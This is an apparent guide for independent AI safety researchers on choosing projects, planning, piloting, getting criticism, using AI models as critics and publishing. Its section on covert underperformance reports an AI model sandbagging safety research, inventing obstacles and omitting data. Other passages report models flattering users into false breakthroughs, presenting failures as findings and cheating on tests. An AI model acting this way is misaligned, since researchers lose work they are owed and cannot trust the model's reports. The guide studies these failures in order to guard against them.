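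Some readers thought Casper had gone too far. One argued that reinventing and reframing ideas can be valuable. Another objected to Casper's claim that detecting deception is almost the same technical problem as detecting trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model to be triggered by a particular cue. A trojan makes the model behave very differently when the cue appears, but a deceptive model's behaviour might not change much. If you find an older problem that resembles yours, it is therefore worth reading about it and trying its methods, but you don't necessarily need to drop the project.

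Relevant work may also be in a neighbouring field. AI ethics deals with present harms such as bias, and overlaps with AI safety on questions like how people can understand and supervise complicated systems. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. They sorted the papers partly by keyword and left out preprints, so the exact figure is weak evidence about independents, many of whom publish elsewhere. Researchers also seem to read little of the other field's work. According to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), most papers in each field never refer to the other, including 75% of AI ethics papers. Someone studying how to supervise AI systems should probably search for "accountability"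 as well as "oversight".

No search will find unpublished work. In *So You Want to Contribute to AI Governance Research*, Anaeli V. (2026) describes looking for a useful project by reading project descriptions from fellowships and contacting researchers, then finding a promising question about AI and biosecurity on a list. After defining the scope and mapping the existing regulations, Anaeli V. learned that somebody at another organisation was already working on a nearly identical topic. Several experts had been willing to help, but each knew only about their own work and none had heard of the other project.

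This was one person's experience, and talking to more experts might not have helped. It might be better to ask people who see many proposals, such as fellowship organisers and grantmakers, although they may have to keep what they know confidential. Lists of open problems can also help. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* has columns for existing work, people currently working on a problem, and people who want help. But such lists quickly go out of date, and newcomers who use the same list may choose the same question. Anaeli V. suggests that anyone who takes a project from a list should add a dated comment, so later readers can ask whether the work is still active.

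A project that overlaps with someone else's can still be worthwhile. Aaron Scher, who was reviewing applications from AI governance researchers, replied under Anaeli V.'s post that he wouldn't much mind if an applicant's project resembled something released at the same time, as long as it made its own contribution. He added that separate teams working on the same question often have different ideas, and that some researchers think people almost never get scooped because projects usually differ in some important way. Anaeli V. answered that the project had only reached the preparation stage and wouldn't have been distinct enough when finished. How much duplication matters seems to depend on why someone is doing the project. Someone building skills or a portfolio still benefits, but if the aim was to tell the field something new, the time was mostly wasted.

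Researchers disagree about how much to read before starting. Casper has often heard people advise junior researchers to start projects instead of reading much, and thinks this causes blind spots. Nanda gives similar advice, telling people to spend at most a month on the basics and then learn by doing research. But Nanda also lists repeating earlier work as a common mistake and tells people to check first. Whether the result is new hardly matters for a practice project of a few days, but a few days of searching is worthwhile before a project that will take months. Hobbhahn doesn't think people need to finish every paper they open, and finds that alternating between skimming papers and doing the work is often most effective.

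### Replication or something new

Replicating a published experiment helps someone working alone because there is a known result to compare with. If the numbers are very different, something is wrong, and the researcher can look for the bug. In an original experiment, a bug may produce an exciting result that nobody questions. With replication, beginners also avoid the hardest part of research for them, which is deciding what to study. Nanda suggests that newcomers work around their lack of judgement by slightly extending an existing paper or getting a problem from a mentor.

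Replication may also help other researchers. Nanda warns that many papers are highly misleading or simply false, so it is useful to check a result that people are already building on. Repeating a result that nobody uses mostly helps the person who does it. When a replication fails, it is often unclear who made the mistake, so the researcher should ask the original authors about any details missing from the paper before announcing the failure.

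The case for doing original work is stronger when there is little to replicate. Someone working on the theory of agency might find arguments and definitions but no experiments to replicate. They could explain and connect existing ideas instead. One reader of Hobbhahn's post thought this would be very valuable, because the field produces more ideas than its researchers can absorb.

A researcher could also combine the two by spending the first few weeks reproducing a paper and then changing one thing, such as the model or the type of task. If the replication fails, the researcher will know before building on the paper's result. For the invented project, this would mean reproducing a published probe before training one to detect disabled tests.

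### Writing the plan

Hobbhahn recommends writing a document of perhaps two or three pages before starting. It should give the goal, the theory of change and the concrete steps, and explain how the project relates to other research. That is long enough for somebody else to find mistakes in the plan, and short enough for a busy person to read.

The goal should be specific enough that the project could fail to meet it. "Understand deception in coding agents" could describe almost any project on the topic. A reader can more easily criticise a plan to test whether a probe detects disabled tests more reliably than a classifier that reads only the agent's code. They might know that the classifier already catches nearly all of them, which would leave little room for the probe to improve on it.

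Beyond the items on Hobbhahn's list, the plan could specify which result would make the researcher stop, when they will check, and what others would learn if the answer is no. It could also identify the part most likely to fail and schedule it first. For example, if nobody has a good collection of cases in which agents disabled tests, the researcher should try to make one before writing any code for the probe.

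Some people object to planning research because they can't know what they will find. Hobbhahn prefers to decide at the start to publish a post that answers the research question, even if the answer is that several things were tried and none worked. Nanda puts more weight on exploration, and often spends over half of a project trying to understand what is going on and what the plan should be. Nanda thinks beginners get stuck because they believe they should always have a clear plan.

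These views are easier to reconcile if exploration has a time limit. Nanda's rule is to change approach after two hours without learning anything and to consider picking another problem after two or three dead ends. That pace suits interpretability, where an experiment on a small model may take minutes, but would be far too fast for a mathematical proof or a study of legislation. A theorist could instead set aside three weeks to explore, and write down beforehand what they would need to have by the end.

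### Getting the plan criticised

Wentworth's claim that experienced researchers answer direct requests more readily than they comment on posts is plausible, though not backed by figures. A post is addressed to everyone, so no particular reader has a reason to spend an hour explaining what is wrong with it. Someone who receives a message knows that the sender wants criticism and will probably read the reply, and can be blunter in private.

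Hobbhahn suggests writing to people you have met at conferences or who have posted about similar topics. The first message should be short and friendly and ask whether they would look at the plan, and the document should follow once they agree. It usually makes sense to ask a relevant paper's first author, who did most of the work and probably gets fewer requests than a famous co-author. People who don't have time may be able to suggest someone else.

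If you ask for feedback too early, people will tell you things you could have worked out yourself, but if you wait too long, you may have spent weeks on a plan that can't work. Scher finds that junior people who ask for feedback have usually spent less than half an hour on an idea, which is then too vague to judge. He suggests first spending a couple of hours surveying the literature, writing a detailed plan and testing some of the riskiest parts, though he wasn't sure whether this was asking too much.

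Hobbhahn doesn't expect detailed comments at this stage. The main thing to find out is whether a more senior person thinks the project is worthwhile and something an independent researcher could do. "What do you think?" invites a polite answer, so it is better to ask questions that make criticism easy:

- What is most likely to make this fail?
- Do you know of anyone who has tried it, including anyone who gave up?
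- If it worked, would you do anything differently?
- How likely do you think it is to produce a useful result?

The third question tests the theory of change. If the intended users wouldn't do anything differently because of the result, the project needs a different audience or question. The fourth is useful because people may call a project interesting even if they would give it only a one in ten chance of succeeding.

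Critics will disagree with each other, especially in a field without agreed standards. Some objections are about facts, such as whether a dataset exists, and the researcher can check these. Others come from a different view of what matters. If one critic out of four says the whole approach is hopeless, the researcher can ask what evidence would change that person's mind and see if the project could provide it. If all four independently name the same flaw, they are probably right.

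One round of criticism isn't enough, because the plan will change. Good times to ask again are after the first results and once the write-up has an outline. A reader who has already seen the plan will need less explanation, but a new reader is more likely to notice what everyone involved takes for granted. Informal criticism doesn't replace peer review, but it comes early enough to affect what the researcher does.

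### Collaborators, accountability partners and shared offices

A collaborator has more reason than an outside reader to find mistakes, because the work is also theirs. Hobbhahn lists motivation, shared ideas and debugging each other's thinking as advantages, and says that a collaboration can be anything from a short monthly call to working closely together. Most people don't announce what they are working on, so an independent researcher will probably have to look for collaborators. Messaging someone who has written a related forum post is a reasonable start.

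It is hard to know in advance whether two people will work well together, but a short project lets them find out without a large commitment. Scher recommended hackathons, including Apart Research's sprints, in which people spend a few days on a small AI safety project. These events also give someone without a mentor a reason to finish something. *Hitchhikers Guide to Research* (2025) suggests joining an open science community, where people outside universities contribute to shared research. For interpretability, examples include the Open Source Mechanistic Interpretability group on Slack and the chat server of EleutherAI, which develops and studies open AI models.

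An accountability partner, unlike a critic, asks whether you did what you said you would do, and doesn't need to understand the research. When he started supervising, Nanda was surprised by how much a weekly check-in could help. Those meetings were with an experienced researcher, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from accountability rather than advice. Two independent researchers who talk every week will probably get some of the benefit of accountability. Each could also bring one result for the other to spend ten minutes trying to explain away.

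Shared offices mainly make it easier to concentrate and to meet people. In 2025 there were local AI safety hubs in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and in 2026 Foresight Institute offered places at its hubs in San Francisco and Berlin. Before paying for a desk or moving city, it is worth asking who works there and on what. *My first year in AI alignment* reports that having paid students sit nearby made it easier to concentrate, but that nobody regularly discussed the research with the author. Even in a shared office, a person can work hard on a project that an expert would have advised against.

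Anaeli V. proposes that fellowships introduce rejected applicants to each other so they can form working groups. When project leaders dropped out of some fellowships, the organisers encouraged their teams to continue alone, but Anaeli V. points out that those teams already had a project and a timetable. Applicants could ask the organisers for introductions without waiting for a formal scheme.

### An invented example of a pilot

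A pilot is a small version of a project that shows whether the rest is worth doing. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the researcher with the probe asks several people and then estimates that the project has a 30% chance of producing a useful result in six months. A three-week pilot would test the probe on one small model. Suppose also that 90% of projects that would produce a useful result if completed pass the pilot, as do 30% of those that wouldn't, perhaps because of luck or a bug.

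Imagine 100 such projects, 30 good and 70 bad. The pilot passes 27 of the good ones and 21 of the bad ones, so 27 of the 48 that pass are good. Of the 52 that fail, only 3 are good. In terms of probabilities:

P(good | pass) = (0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.30) = 0.27 / 0.48 ≈ 56%

P(good | fail) = (0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.70) = 0.03 / 0.52 ≈ 6%

Passing makes the project slightly more likely than not to succeed, which is a reason to continue but not to be confident. Failing is much more decisive, because it leaves the project with a 6% chance. Spending five more months on it would be hard to justify if the researcher has another idea with a 30% chance.

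The pilot also saves time. Without it, 100 projects of 26 weeks each take 2,600 weeks and produce 30 useful results, or about 87 weeks per result. With it, each of the 100 projects takes three weeks and the 48 that pass take another 23 weeks each, for a total of 1,404 weeks and 27 useful results, or 52 weeks per result. The researcher loses 3 of the 30 useful results but spends about 40% less time per result, provided there are other projects of similar quality to move on to.

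These benefits depend on bad projects usually failing the pilot. If 70% of bad projects passed instead of 30%, a pass would raise the chance of success only from 30% to 36%. This can easily happen when researchers judge their own pilots, since almost any result can look encouraging to someone who wants to continue. The researcher should therefore decide what counts as a pass beforehand and send the criterion to someone else. Running a pilot is pointless if the researcher would continue even after it failed. Hobbhahn applies a similar test when deciding whether to drop something, asking how likely further exploration is to change the final decision.

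Suppose the researcher finishes the plan in December 2026 and starts on Monday 4 January 2027. The six months might look like this:

| Date | What should be finished | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | The pilot on one small model | Stop if the probe doesn't beat a classifier that reads only the code by the margin set in December, or does just as well on an untrained model. Post a short account of the failure within a week. |
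| 26 March | The same test on a larger model and new kinds of coding task | Stop if the advantage has disappeared, and write up where the probe worked and where it didn't. |
| 7 May | All planned experiments | Start no new ones, even if the results are untidy. Send an outline to two readers. |
| 28 May | A full draft | Run only the checks that readers say the main claim needs. |
| 2 July | The published write-up, code and data | End the project. Any follow-up needs its own plan. |

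If the March test separated good projects from bad ones as well as the pilot did, and its errors were unrelated to the pilot's, passing it would raise the chance of success from 56% to about 79%, and failing would cut it to about 16%. But the errors could easily be related, because a bug that gives the probe the right answers would let it pass both tests. Someone else should therefore run the code before March.

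Nanda recommends more frequent decisions, with sprints of one or two weeks and a default of switching projects unless the current one seems truly promising. This suits someone who is still learning and has time to try many things, but a researcher who always switches when a project gets difficult will never finish anything. Being stuck is normal, as *So you want to work on technical AI safety* points out, and is not by itself a reason to stop. The dates in the table help because the researcher chose the criteria before getting stuck. Between those dates, the researcher can keep working on a difficult problem without deciding every morning whether to give up.

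Stopping in January would leave five months remaining on a six-month grant. The researcher could avoid an awkward conversation with the funder by describing the pilot in the application and naming a second project to switch to if the pilot fails.

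## Using AI models as assistants and critics

### What one person can now do

The researcher with the invented probe could hand most of the three-week pilot to an AI agent, a model that works through a long task by writing code, running it and reading the results. This no longer requires a grant, since OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is available for $20 a month, according to *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), a review by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

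Agents are also good at some parts of research that used to require experience. P-Zero Research's *TasteVal* (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research and measured how much computation their experiments needed to reach a given score. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The test also supplied the problems, so it doesn't show whether models can choose good ones.

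Models do worse on less clearly defined work. Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, graded models on its own tasks by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models met 65% of the criteria, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these outputs if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models being tested. A later test, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the employee standard.

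A colleague would probably have asked about the empty answers, but someone working alone may read only the agent's summary, which is usually fluent and confident. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He thinks its remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors, which presumably makes them harder to notice too.

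### How a conversation produces a false breakthrough

Sycophancy affects everyone who uses these models, but people with colleagues soon hear other opinions. If nobody else has read an independent researcher's work, a model's opinion is the only one available.

The LessWrong contributor eggsyntax wrote *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* (September 2025) for people whom a large language model (LLM) had helped convince that they had made an important discovery. eggsyntax meant the post mainly for people partly outside science, since others would already have someone to share their ideas with.

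A false breakthrough tends to develop gradually. The user describes a vague idea and the model helps develop it, perhaps into equations or code, so it looks more like science although nobody has tested it. The user's messages also show what the user hopes to hear, and in a long conversation the replies increasingly fit those hopes. If the user doubts the idea, the model may reply that such scepticism shows how sound it is. If the user pastes in someone else's criticism, the model may explain why the critic is wrong.

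The result can be nonsense that looks technical. In rejected LessWrong posts and on a Reddit forum for LLM-assisted physics, eggsyntax saw formulas that added quantities with incompatible units. But people can also fool themselves without a model. One commenter seemed to have proved that P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The commenter had found a way to turn hard problems into easy ones, but later realised that turning the easy solutions back into solutions to the original problems was itself hard. Working through one small example from start to finish might have exposed the mistake.

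Another reader came across eggsyntax's post while immersed in a project that matched its list of warning signs, and felt crushed and humiliated. The reader half-decided that the post didn't apply, because the AI had only helped to organise the reasoning, and kept working with a constant sense of dread. None of the experts the reader contacted replied. The reader didn't want to post the ideas publicly in case they were good, and eventually decided to prepare something for peer review, because reviewers would have to try to evaluate it in good faith.

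The reader never said the ideas were wrong, and warned that posts like eggsyntax's could discourage people whose ideas are sensible. But secrecy had ruled out the easiest way to check them, which was to post a short version. Somebody else might have used the idea, but that seems minor compared with months of dread.

### eggsyntax's warning signs and three-step check

The clearest warning sign on eggsyntax's list is that a model has confirmed an important breakthrough, in a conversation of more than eight turns or with memory of earlier conversations switched on. The model may also have praised the user's brilliance or assured the user that they aren't crazy. The idea often combines several fields and uses new terminology or words such as "recursive", "fractal", "quantum" and "emergent". Other signs are that the user hasn't published peer-reviewed research in the area, has had help from the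 model with code or mathematics, and is puzzled that experts don't respond.

Several of these signs fit almost any independent AI safety researcher, since most newcomers have no peer-reviewed papers, use models to write code and get few replies. The signs about praise and confirmation are probably more informative, because someone who only uses a model to fix bugs wouldn't show them.

The first step of the check takes a few minutes. The user opens a different leading model, preferably on a new account and at least with memory and personalisation off, and decides in advance how much weight to give its answer. The user then attaches a document describing the work and asks for a critical analysis. In a prompt written for this step, eggsyntax asks how valid and novel the project is, whether it is science, art or something else, and whether the mathematics is correct. eggsyntax also mentions that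 some people do interesting research with LLMs while others only believe they do, and asks which is the case here. The model is told to consider several hypotheses, give each a probability, and finish with an email to the author. The prompt avoids implying that the user is the author, because models often respond with validation when they have reason to think the user wrote the work.

eggsyntax warns against showing a critical answer to the model that helped with the project, because a model that has fooled someone once will probably do so again. The new model may also start fooling them if the discussion goes on long enough.

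Readers tried the first step with mixed results. One submitted a deliberately crank-like essay arguing that ageing extends lifespan. Gemini 2.5 Pro praised it lavishly, GPT-5 Thinking was more critical, and Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the reader's own opinion. In a separate test, a reader asked GPT-5 Pro to compare several well-known essays with a long text that AI models had written and repeatedly revised. GPT-5 Pro ranked the AI text first, although the reader considered it slop and hadn't read the final version. Those models are now old, but similar tests are easy to run on newer ones.

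The second step takes more work than the first and matters more. The user states a specific, quantitative hypothesis, designs an experiment that could disprove it, and preregisters the experiment by publicly recording the prediction and planned analysis before collecting data. The user then runs the experiment. If the results don't disprove the hypothesis, the third step is to write the shortest and clearest account possible, link to the data and the model's evaluation, and politely ask for feedback.

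Charlie Steiner objected in the comments that science isn't a fixed set of requirements to meet. Scientists also make observations without a hypothesis, build equipment, or find a simpler theory that makes the same predictions as the old one. Some explain existing results and leave new experiments to others. Steiner thought that people who believed they had made a breakthrough might see such requirements as an attempt to exclude them. Steiner would instead ask whether they know the state of the art in their field and whether they have done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists.

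eggsyntax agreed with most of this but kept the second step. The post had to be short, and many of the ideas it was aimed at were too vague to predict anything. If it said that a hypothesis or experiment wasn't always necessary, the people who had been fooled would assume that their own ideas were exceptions.

This is a good reason to keep the warning simple, but researchers who aren't in the middle of a supposed breakthrough can use Steiner's version too. Someone running experiments on models can follow the second step almost exactly. That step fits the theory of agency less well, and eggsyntax exempts pure mathematics from it. A theorist could explain the strongest existing approach to the problem, show a case that the new idea handles better, and ask someone who uses the existing approach whether the explanation is fair.

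Another commenter pointed out that a result can be correct and new but of no interest to any field. A conference reviewer replied that such papers were common. eggsyntax left importance out of the check because it is harder to judge objectively, so sound work can pass the check and still go unused.

### How well models judge research proposals

A model can avoid flattery and still have poor judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers do. Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write proposals for empirical projects and asked researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and which the researchers had judged with strong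 confidence.

They estimated that other researchers would agree with 77% of these choices. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with 60%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of agents, scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. The margin of error was about 10 percentage points for each model, so the test can't rank the models reliably, and even Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from chance.

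*TASTE* measures agreement with researchers, who could all be wrong. Before the discussions and filtering, the researchers' agreement with each other was only 53%, partly because people misread proposals, which they could correct once they talked. A LessWrong commenter doubted that the judges had the resources to form a considered opinion. An independent researcher should therefore not take one expert's quick verdict as final either, but can at least ask the expert to explain it.

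Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When two proposals answered the same question, models may have given too much weight to how closely each one answered it. A researcher choosing between two ways to carry out a project has to make this harder, same-question comparison.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness in proposals that models write. It gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers that people published in 2026. The models proposed the tasks and general methods that researchers went on to use, but rarely the concrete approaches. Experts rated proposals without knowing which came from AI, and the AI proposals compared least favorably with the human papers on expected success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, so they were probably not overlooked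 opportunities.

Several models may also make the same mistake. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) asked models to choose between possible next steps for 19 machine-learning papers. When the models disagreed with the papers' authors, they often agreed with each other. Those authors weren't necessarily right, but agreement between models is not the same as several independent opinions.

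Suppose a researcher can't decide between two projects and asks a model whose choice matches that of experienced researchers 60% of the time. The answer raises the chance that they would prefer the chosen project from 50% to 60%. If a second model is equally accurate, makes its errors independently and gives the same answer, the chance becomes

0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.36 / 0.52 ≈ 69%

If the second model always chooses the same project as the first, the chance stays at 60%. The true chance is probably in between, and even 69% is lower than the figure for one researcher.

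Models are also poor judges of their own work. Hong found that they preferred their own output to better human work. Maynard, who has almost 40 years of experience, describes a similar case in *Publish or Perish*. Fable 5 had written a paper extending Maynard's research, and Maynard edited it line by line to make it more readable. Fable and the other models Maynard asked nearly all preferred the unedited version. Maynard might have been wrong, but a model's preference for its own rewrite is not a good enough reason to accept it.

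A score out of ten is even less useful than a comparison. The Center for AI Safety tested whether AI judges could replace people in grading AI agents' freelance work. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the AI judge ranked the agents correctly, but its score for one was almost three times too high. But *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) found that many models changed their answers to comparisons when the two options were swapped, and it counted an answer as correct only if the model gave it in both orders.

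### When an agent quietly does less

People use agents to run experiments as well as to criticize work, and some agents may do worse work because the subject is AI safety. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes how researchers noticed GPT-6 Astra adding unnecessary prerequisites, abandoning solutions that worked, and reporting obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused. A project to evaluate sabotage by models was stuck for days, then moved quickly once the researchers switched to another model.

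OpenAI tested this with pairs of coding tasks. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news summary of the report, says the code in each pair was technically the same, and only the names, comments and documentation differed. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the task was framed as safety research, and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

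Open refusals explained little of the gap, which was still 5 percentage points after OpenAI excluded them. It fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI also removed every attempt in which Astra's written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. Telling Astra to be careful made the gap 50% larger. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026) quotes Marcus Williams's explanation that Astra treats safety research tasks as suspicious but doesn't openly refuse them. Safety research often involves work, such as training a model to evade monitoring, that resembles what developers train models not to help with. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research, but couldn't rule out motives that didn't appear in the written reasoning.

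Neel Nanda commented that an aligned model would tell the user that it didn't want to help. An earlier UK AI Security Institute test, described by Souly, Kirk and colleagues in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found no confirmed sabotage by four models, although two Claude models frequently refused to take part in safety research. An open refusal is inconvenient, but the researcher at least knows to look for another tool. The problem may have continued after GPT-6 Astra, since OpenAI's own tests, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found the newer models more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

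An independent researcher can't easily repeat OpenAI's experiment. Detecting a drop from 16% to 10% with 80% reliability takes roughly 490 graded items under each description, even if the items are independent. But the researcher can check for particular kinds of missing work. In one of OpenAI's cases, Astra left the grading model's reasoning out of a data export and didn't mention it. In another, it filtered out some of the test examples. Someone who had written down how many rows and columns to expect would have noticed both.

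If an agent reports an obstacle, the researcher should ask for the exact error message and try to reproduce it. If the agent concludes that an approach doesn't work, a model from a different company should try the same task before the researcher drops the project or publishes a negative result. Suppose the researcher with the probe asks an agent to collect examples of other agents disabling tests, and it finds only twelve. There may be few examples to find, or the agent may have stopped looking.

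The choice of model also matters for more ordinary kinds of cheating, such as looking up an answer key. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that cheating rates in a Center for AI Safety test ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on the test, said that instructions such as "do your own work" sometimes help.

### What automation leaves for a person to do

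Agents can now do some kinds of safety research better than people can in a day. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour on one GPU, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

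The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a model was honest in 60% of cases before training and 80% afterwards, the method closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across several tests, so a method that improved one test but left another unchanged scored zero.

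Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The researchers received $150 an hour, while each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees. Five agents running for 48 hours would therefore cost about $960, plus the GPUs.

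The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't see how their ideas performed and then improve them. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as direct. But the best methods also worked on larger models and on a test that the agents had never seen, so the improvements were real. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help them.

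They think people should choose or build the tests, agents should search for methods, and people should then refine the most promising ones. Someone with a year available could look for failures that have no test because they are new or rare, or that appear only when an agent works for several days. A test for such failures would also give automated researchers something to improve.

Others put more weight on research whose success no test can measure. Baig and colleagues give the example of forecasting the risks from future AI systems. People still seem to have better judgement than models here, though Baig and colleagues think future models could catch up. A researcher who chooses such a problem only because models are bad at it may therefore lose that advantage before finishing. A flattering model can also mislead a researcher longest in this kind of work, since no experiment will show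 that the model is wrong.

Mazeika told IT Brew that recent incidents had made the work more urgent, and that it might make sense to put off longer-term scientific understanding in favour of practical measurements. This is a reason to choose a three-month project that somebody can use immediately over a three-year theory. The opposite argument is that if agents take over the short, measurable projects, an independent researcher can contribute more by spending a year on a problem that is hard to define. The better choice depends partly on how soon dangerous systems arrive, which researchers disagree about.

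It is now hard to justify spending a year inventing training methods to improve scores on public tests, unless the main purpose is to learn. Chen and colleagues' agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour. Agents have less of an advantage if every attempt takes a month, or requires interviews or access to people's private records, and choosing well at the start then matters much more. The former accountant who knows how people hide things from auditors could use that knowledge to build a realistic test for deception, then let agents look for ways to pass it.

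It is worth giving a question to an agent for a weekend before committing a year to it. If the agent produces most of the answer, the researcher can check it, publish it and spend the year on something else. If the agent fails, its attempt may show which part needs a person, but the researcher should rule out another case of covert underperformance.

### A procedure for using models as critics

Models are most useful as critics when they find a specific mistake that the researcher can confirm. This procedure combines eggsyntax's first step with precautions from the studies above and a few untested additions.

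1. **Prepare a short document.** State the main claim, the evidence and what would show the claim to be wrong. Write down how you will respond to a critical answer before you ask for one.

2. **Start a new conversation.** Use a model that hasn't worked on the project, with memory and personalisation off. Present the document as somebody else's. One of eggsyntax's commenters got more useful feedback on a grant application by mentioning involvement in the grant process without saying that the application was their own.

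3. **Test the critic.** Make a copy of the document with a serious error that you have put there deliberately, such as a missing control or a wrong sign in an equation. If the model doesn't find it, its approval of the real version means little.

4. **Ask for particular problems.** Ask which step is most likely to fail, what else could explain the result, and which bug could have produced it. One commenter, whose company Coordinal builds research agents, instructs them to assume that any surprising result comes from a bug and to keep debugging until they find it.

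5. **Ask for earlier work.** "Is this new?" invites a yes. Ask the model to search for the closest existing papers, including ones that use different terms, then open them yourself.

6. **Compare in both orders.** If you are choosing between two plans, ask again in a new conversation with the order reversed. Ignore the preference if it changes, and treat agreement between models as weak evidence.

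7. **Check the objections outside the conversation.** Run the code, work through the equation or read the cited paper. Don't ask the model that helped you whether the critic is right. Stop after one or two rounds, because a critic that sees you defending the idea may begin to agree with you.

8. **Show the result to a person.** Send the corrected document to someone who knows the subject, with a list of the objections you couldn't resolve. Write the message yourself, since experts already receive many AI-written claims of breakthroughs, and the forums and arXiv have their own rules about AI-written text.

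## Publishing: how often, where, and under what rules

Under the plan for the invented probe, the researcher publishes nothing before July unless the project fails. Daniel Eth, who advised McCaslin to post more unfinished work, would probably suggest a short account of the pilot in January and another after the test in March.

### The case for publishing early and often

Publishing early lets readers catch errors before the researcher builds on them. If a probe works only because of a bug, a reader who points this out in January saves the researcher five months of work that would be wasted if the comment came in July. This only works if somebody reads the post closely, so it is still worth asking people directly for comments.

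Publishing also lets collaborators find the researcher. If the former software engineer working on optimisation had posted something short in spring 2022, the reader with a similar project might have got in touch months earlier.

Finally, published work lets strangers judge a researcher's skill. An employer can read a post in ten minutes and see whether its author answers criticism sensibly. Several posts over a year also show that the author finishes things, which one long paper shows less clearly.

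### Whether more papers lead to a better best paper

There is also a statistical argument for publishing more. *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact* (Sinatra et al., 2016) found that a scientist's most-cited paper, measured by citations ten years after publication, was equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence of their papers. For a scientist with 20 papers, the first and the last each had about a 5% chance of being the most cited.

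They explained this with a model in which a paper's citations, c, are the product of two numbers:

c = Q × p

Q is specific to each scientist and stays about the same throughout a career. Each paper gets its own value of p, which represents luck. Someone who writes more papers therefore has more chances of a high p.

The study is about the order of a scientist's papers, not what happens when someone decides to write more of them, so it doesn't show that researchers should publish as much as possible. If each paper has a 5% chance of becoming important, someone who writes 4 papers has a 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19% chance of at least one success, and someone who writes 12 has a 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46% chance. But if writing three times as many papers cuts each one's chance by two thirds, the 12 papers give only an 18% chance, and the extra writing has achieved nothing. Splitting one study into three papers doesn't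 help much either, since all three depend on the same idea.

The scientists in the study had also been publishing for decades. Their later papers were no more likely than their earlier ones to be their best, but a self-taught beginner's fifth project could easily be much better than the first. Citations are a poor measure of whether research makes AI safer, because one engineer who adopts a test may matter more than a hundred papers that mention it. The study better supports the more modest claim that one paper's reception is a poor guide to the next one's.

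### Reasons to publish less often

People who publish often may publish papers with little in them. According to 闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, arXiv has complained about narrow, thin papers and about "salami papers", each of which reports one slice of a study that should have stayed whole. 闻乐 also writes that Raphael Wimmer, a human-computer interaction researcher, used an AI tool to produce, in 54 seconds, a paper about an experiment that never happened.

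Every publication also takes somebody's time. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, when its staff and moderators also handled almost 9,000 support tickets. Submissions to its AI category grew more than sixfold over the same two years. An independent researcher who posts every week asks the same few experts to read fifty posts a year, and they may stop opening any of them.

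A weak first publication can also make the next one harder to publish. LessWrong's moderators compare a new user's first post to an admissions essay, and arXiv warns people whose papers it has declined that it will look more closely at their later submissions.

The objections apply more to some channels than others. An author can correct a forum post the same afternoon, but a paper stays on the permanent record once arXiv has announced it, even if the author withdraws it. It therefore seems sensible to send rough notes to a few people as often as they are willing to read them, to post on a forum when there is a result that someone could use or refute, and to post to arXiv only after readers have had a chance to find the mistakes.

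### Results that might help AI capabilities

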